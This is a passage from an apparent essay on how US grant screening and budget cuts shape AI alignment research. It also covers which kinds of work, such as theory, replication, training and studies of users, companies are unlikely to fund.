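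Researchers also can't be sure which subjects are at risk. NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025) says there is no list of words for applicants to avoid. It also says that NSF returns proposals that don't match its priorities, sometimes after panel review, and won't consider appeals of grants it ends for this reason. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a terminated grant on immune cells in the retina. The reason for the termination was unclear, but the grant's description mentioned the cells' "diversity." A cautious researcher who reads about such a case will avoid many words that no official would have objected to.

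The best evidence that researchers react to grant screening comes from economics. *Science under Threat?* (2026) found that economists in the United States used words about gender, race and the environment less often in their papers after the government began screening grants in 2025, even in papers that acknowledged no federal money. About half of the decline came from papers mainly about one of these topics. This suggests that some economists dropped these topics or held back papers on them, while others kept their question and changed the wording. The result is somewhat fragile, because the effect was smaller and could be due to chance when authors were classified only by their own university.

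Officials can also change a grant's wording. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) reports that NIH staff reviewed grants on the health of minority groups, and that some projects kept their money but lost the group's name from their public summaries. In the next year's records, the name appeared for only 3 of 200 projects whose summaries had lost it, compared with 444 of 496 whose summaries had not changed. NIH's count of minority health research fell as a result, although the funded work continued.

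This reverse relabeling could easily happen in alignment. If researchers stop writing "AI safety" in their proposals, a count of safety grants will fall while the research stays the same. The harm comes when they also change their research questions. Someone planning to study whether a popular chatbot manipulates lonely users might instead study whether it answers engineering questions accurately. A record of terminated grants would not include the original project, because nobody proposed it.

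Political challenges to grants can change how researchers describe their work even when no grant is rescinded. After members of Congress questioned NIH grants on sexual behavior in 2003, NIH reviewed every grant on a list of more than 250 and rescinded none. Researchers still reported removing the names of the groups they studied from later summaries. It is unknown how far alignment researchers have done the same. They have less to fear than researchers on inequality because the White House has asked for some of their work, but they have also seen how quickly its priorities change.

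### Work that companies have little reason to do

A government with little money, limited access and slow procedures should probably not compete with companies at testing the newest models. Public money is easier to justify where a company would pay for the research and others would get most of the benefit.

Theory is the clearest example of research that companies have less reason to fund, since a theorem about when an agent can be trusted helps a company's rivals as much as the company that paid for it. Theory also suits grants, because theorists need little equipment, can work without access to model weights, and produce results that last. NSF's standing computing call includes programs on algorithms and on the foundations of communication and information, so theorists can apply without waiting for a call on safety. Several companies still back a fund that pays economists and mathematicians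 to work on alignment.

Independent replication gets too little support. A company that reports a new way to detect deception in its own model has little reason to pay someone to show that the method fails elsewhere. Outsiders can test this on open-weight models. If each replication cost $150,000 (an invented figure), ten a year would cost $1.5 million. But replications fare badly under the usual selection criteria. The Alignment Project, for example, required proposals to go beyond incremental improvements, and a proposal to repeat someone else's experiment would have trouble meeting that requirement. A funder that wants replications would have to reserve money for them and judge them by different criteria.

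Companies also underinvest in training, because a competitor can hire anyone they train. Agarwal reports that NSF awarded a record 2,599 graduate fellowships in 2026, up from 1,500 the year before. Fellows can choose their subject, including alignment. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026) reports that NSF may award fewer next year. Support for undergraduate research has already shrunk. According to an earlier AIP report, researchers counted 52 grants in 2025 for sites where undergraduates spend a summer doing research, down from about 200 a year.

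Studies of how AI affects its users may need public money the most. A company can see millions of conversations, but it has a reason not to publish evidence that its product makes people worse at their jobs. Philanthropy funds some of this work. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) invites research on how long interactions shape a model's behavior, when models manipulate people or seek their approval, and how to help people keep control of their own decisions. However, outside researchers seldom have the conversation records, and a grant can't compel a company to share them, though a regulator or a new law might.

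American public funding is moving away from much of this work. The budget of NSF's social science directorate fell 40 percent between fiscal 2024 and 2026, according to Joel Widder (2026) in *IMHO*. Wen reports that the directorate had made only 84 new awards by late August 2026, about 11 percent of its usual number. Those went mainly to AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, while sociology, economics and political science received none. NSF also won't support research meant to combat misinformation in ways that could infringe on protected speech. The psychologist who studies programmers supervising an AI agent could still qualify for the remaining funding. A colleague studying whether chatbots spread false beliefs among voters would find it much harder to get a grant, and AI companies have little reason to pay for that study.
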